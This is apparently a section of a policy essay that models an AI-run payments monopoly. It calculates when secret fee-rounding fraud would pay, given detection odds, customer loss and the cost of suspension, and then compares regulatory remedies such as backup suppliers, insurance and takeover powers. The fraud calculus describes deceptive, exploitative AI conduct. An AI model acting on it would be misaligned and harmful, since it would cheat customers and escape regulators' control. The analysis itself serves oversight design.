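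### A payments company that takes 18 months to replace

Suppose an AI-run company handles nearly all of a country's card payments, worth $100 billion a year. Its contracts let it charge 0.1 percent, or $100 million, and suppose for simplicity that this is all profit. It could gain another $50 million by secretly rounding up its fees, but there is a 50 percent chance that someone would notice. Banks and shops would need 18 months to build a replacement.

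If a dollar of profit a year from now is worth 90 cents today, all the company's later profits are worth $900 million today. About $770 million of that comes after the first 18 months. The table shows the company's expected loss from the fraud.

| Weight on profit a year ahead | Customers who leave after 18 months | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | All | $384 million |
| 0.9 | One in ten | $38 million |
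| 0.5 | All | $18 million |

The payments company would gain $50 million from the fraud. If it is patient, the prospect of losing more than about 13 percent of its customers is enough to deter it, but an impatient company would not be deterred even by losing them all. The wait for a replacement reduces a patient company's loss by only 15 percent. The greater danger is that hardly any customers will leave when the replacement is ready. Most advertisers that boycotted Facebook came back, and shoppers returned to sued retailers after about six months. The payments company could also apologize and cut its fees just before the replacement was ready.

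Somebody would have to pay for the replacement too. If it cost $300 million and the fraud had cost each of 200,000 shops $250, no shop would build it alone. The new network would also be useless until both shops and cardholders had joined.

The government could suspend the company, but that would stop card payments. If each day without them cost the country $200 million, one day's suspension would do four times as much harm as the fraud, so the threat of suspension would fail Thompson's test of credibility. A fine would not interrupt payments, and one of more than $100 million would deter the fraud as long as the company expected to pay it whenever someone noticed the fraud.

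An encompassing interest would keep the company from ruining the shops, but it could still exploit them. Suppose the company could set any fee it liked, and each percentage point of the fee drove away 5 percent of the original trade. It would earn most at 10 percent, which would halve the trade and bring in $5 billion a year. At 12 percent it would collect only $4.8 billion. Self-interest would therefore limit the fee, but only once it reached 100 times the original rate.

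People who never dealt with the company would have even less protection. If it let thieves move stolen money through its network, the victims would have no business to take elsewhere, and the shops would have little reason to leave.

### Comparing the remedies

Regulators have already tried versions of the main remedies on organizations that people run. How well they would work on AI-run ones is conjecture.

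| Remedy | What it would change | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Customers could leave sooner | The Air Force's two rocket suppliers |
| Portable records | Leaving would cost less | Toll-free phone numbers |
| A cap on growth | Delay in reforming would cost future profit | Wells Fargo |
| Strict liability | The organization would owe compensation even if it had been careful | California's wildfire law |
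| Power to take over operations | The service could continue under new management | Plans for winding up large banks |

A second supplier would help most in the payments example, because several other remedies depend on it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares such backup to the spare parts that engineers build into safety-critical machines. It suggests obligations that grow with a company's importance to society, and public support for newcomers. If a second payments company could take over within three months instead of 18, the profit at risk for an impatient company would rise from $35 million to $84 million. The government could also suspend the first company at a much lower cost.

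Spare capacity is expensive, however, and someone has to pay for it every year even if it is never used. It would also provide little security if both suppliers relied on the same AI model, since a fault in that model could affect both at once.

Portable records are cheaper, but they are of little use until customers have another provider to take them to. A growth cap also works poorly without other providers. Other banks could take the deposits that Wells Fargo had to refuse, but a cap on the only payments company would leave new shops without a provider.

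Strict liability does not depend on customers leaving, and it can compensate people who never dealt with the organization. But a payments company with $200 million in assets cannot pay a $1 billion claim, which is why Hanson's suggestion of compulsory insurance matters. An insurer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to inspect the company and charge it more for taking risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that several startups and traditional insurers such as Munich Re already offer cover for AI, but that it is too early to tell whether the cover makes developers more careful. A monopolist might also pass its premiums on to customers who cannot leave.

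The power to take over operations would let a government remove the owners, or the AI itself, without stopping the service. The threat to use it would not be credible if nobody else knew how to run the system. Even a well-prepared plan may go unused, as happened with Credit Suisse. With an AI-run company, regulators would need the passwords, the software and a team of people or other AIs that had practiced using them. If the company ran a payments network, regulators could test the power by having that team run the network for a weekend each year.
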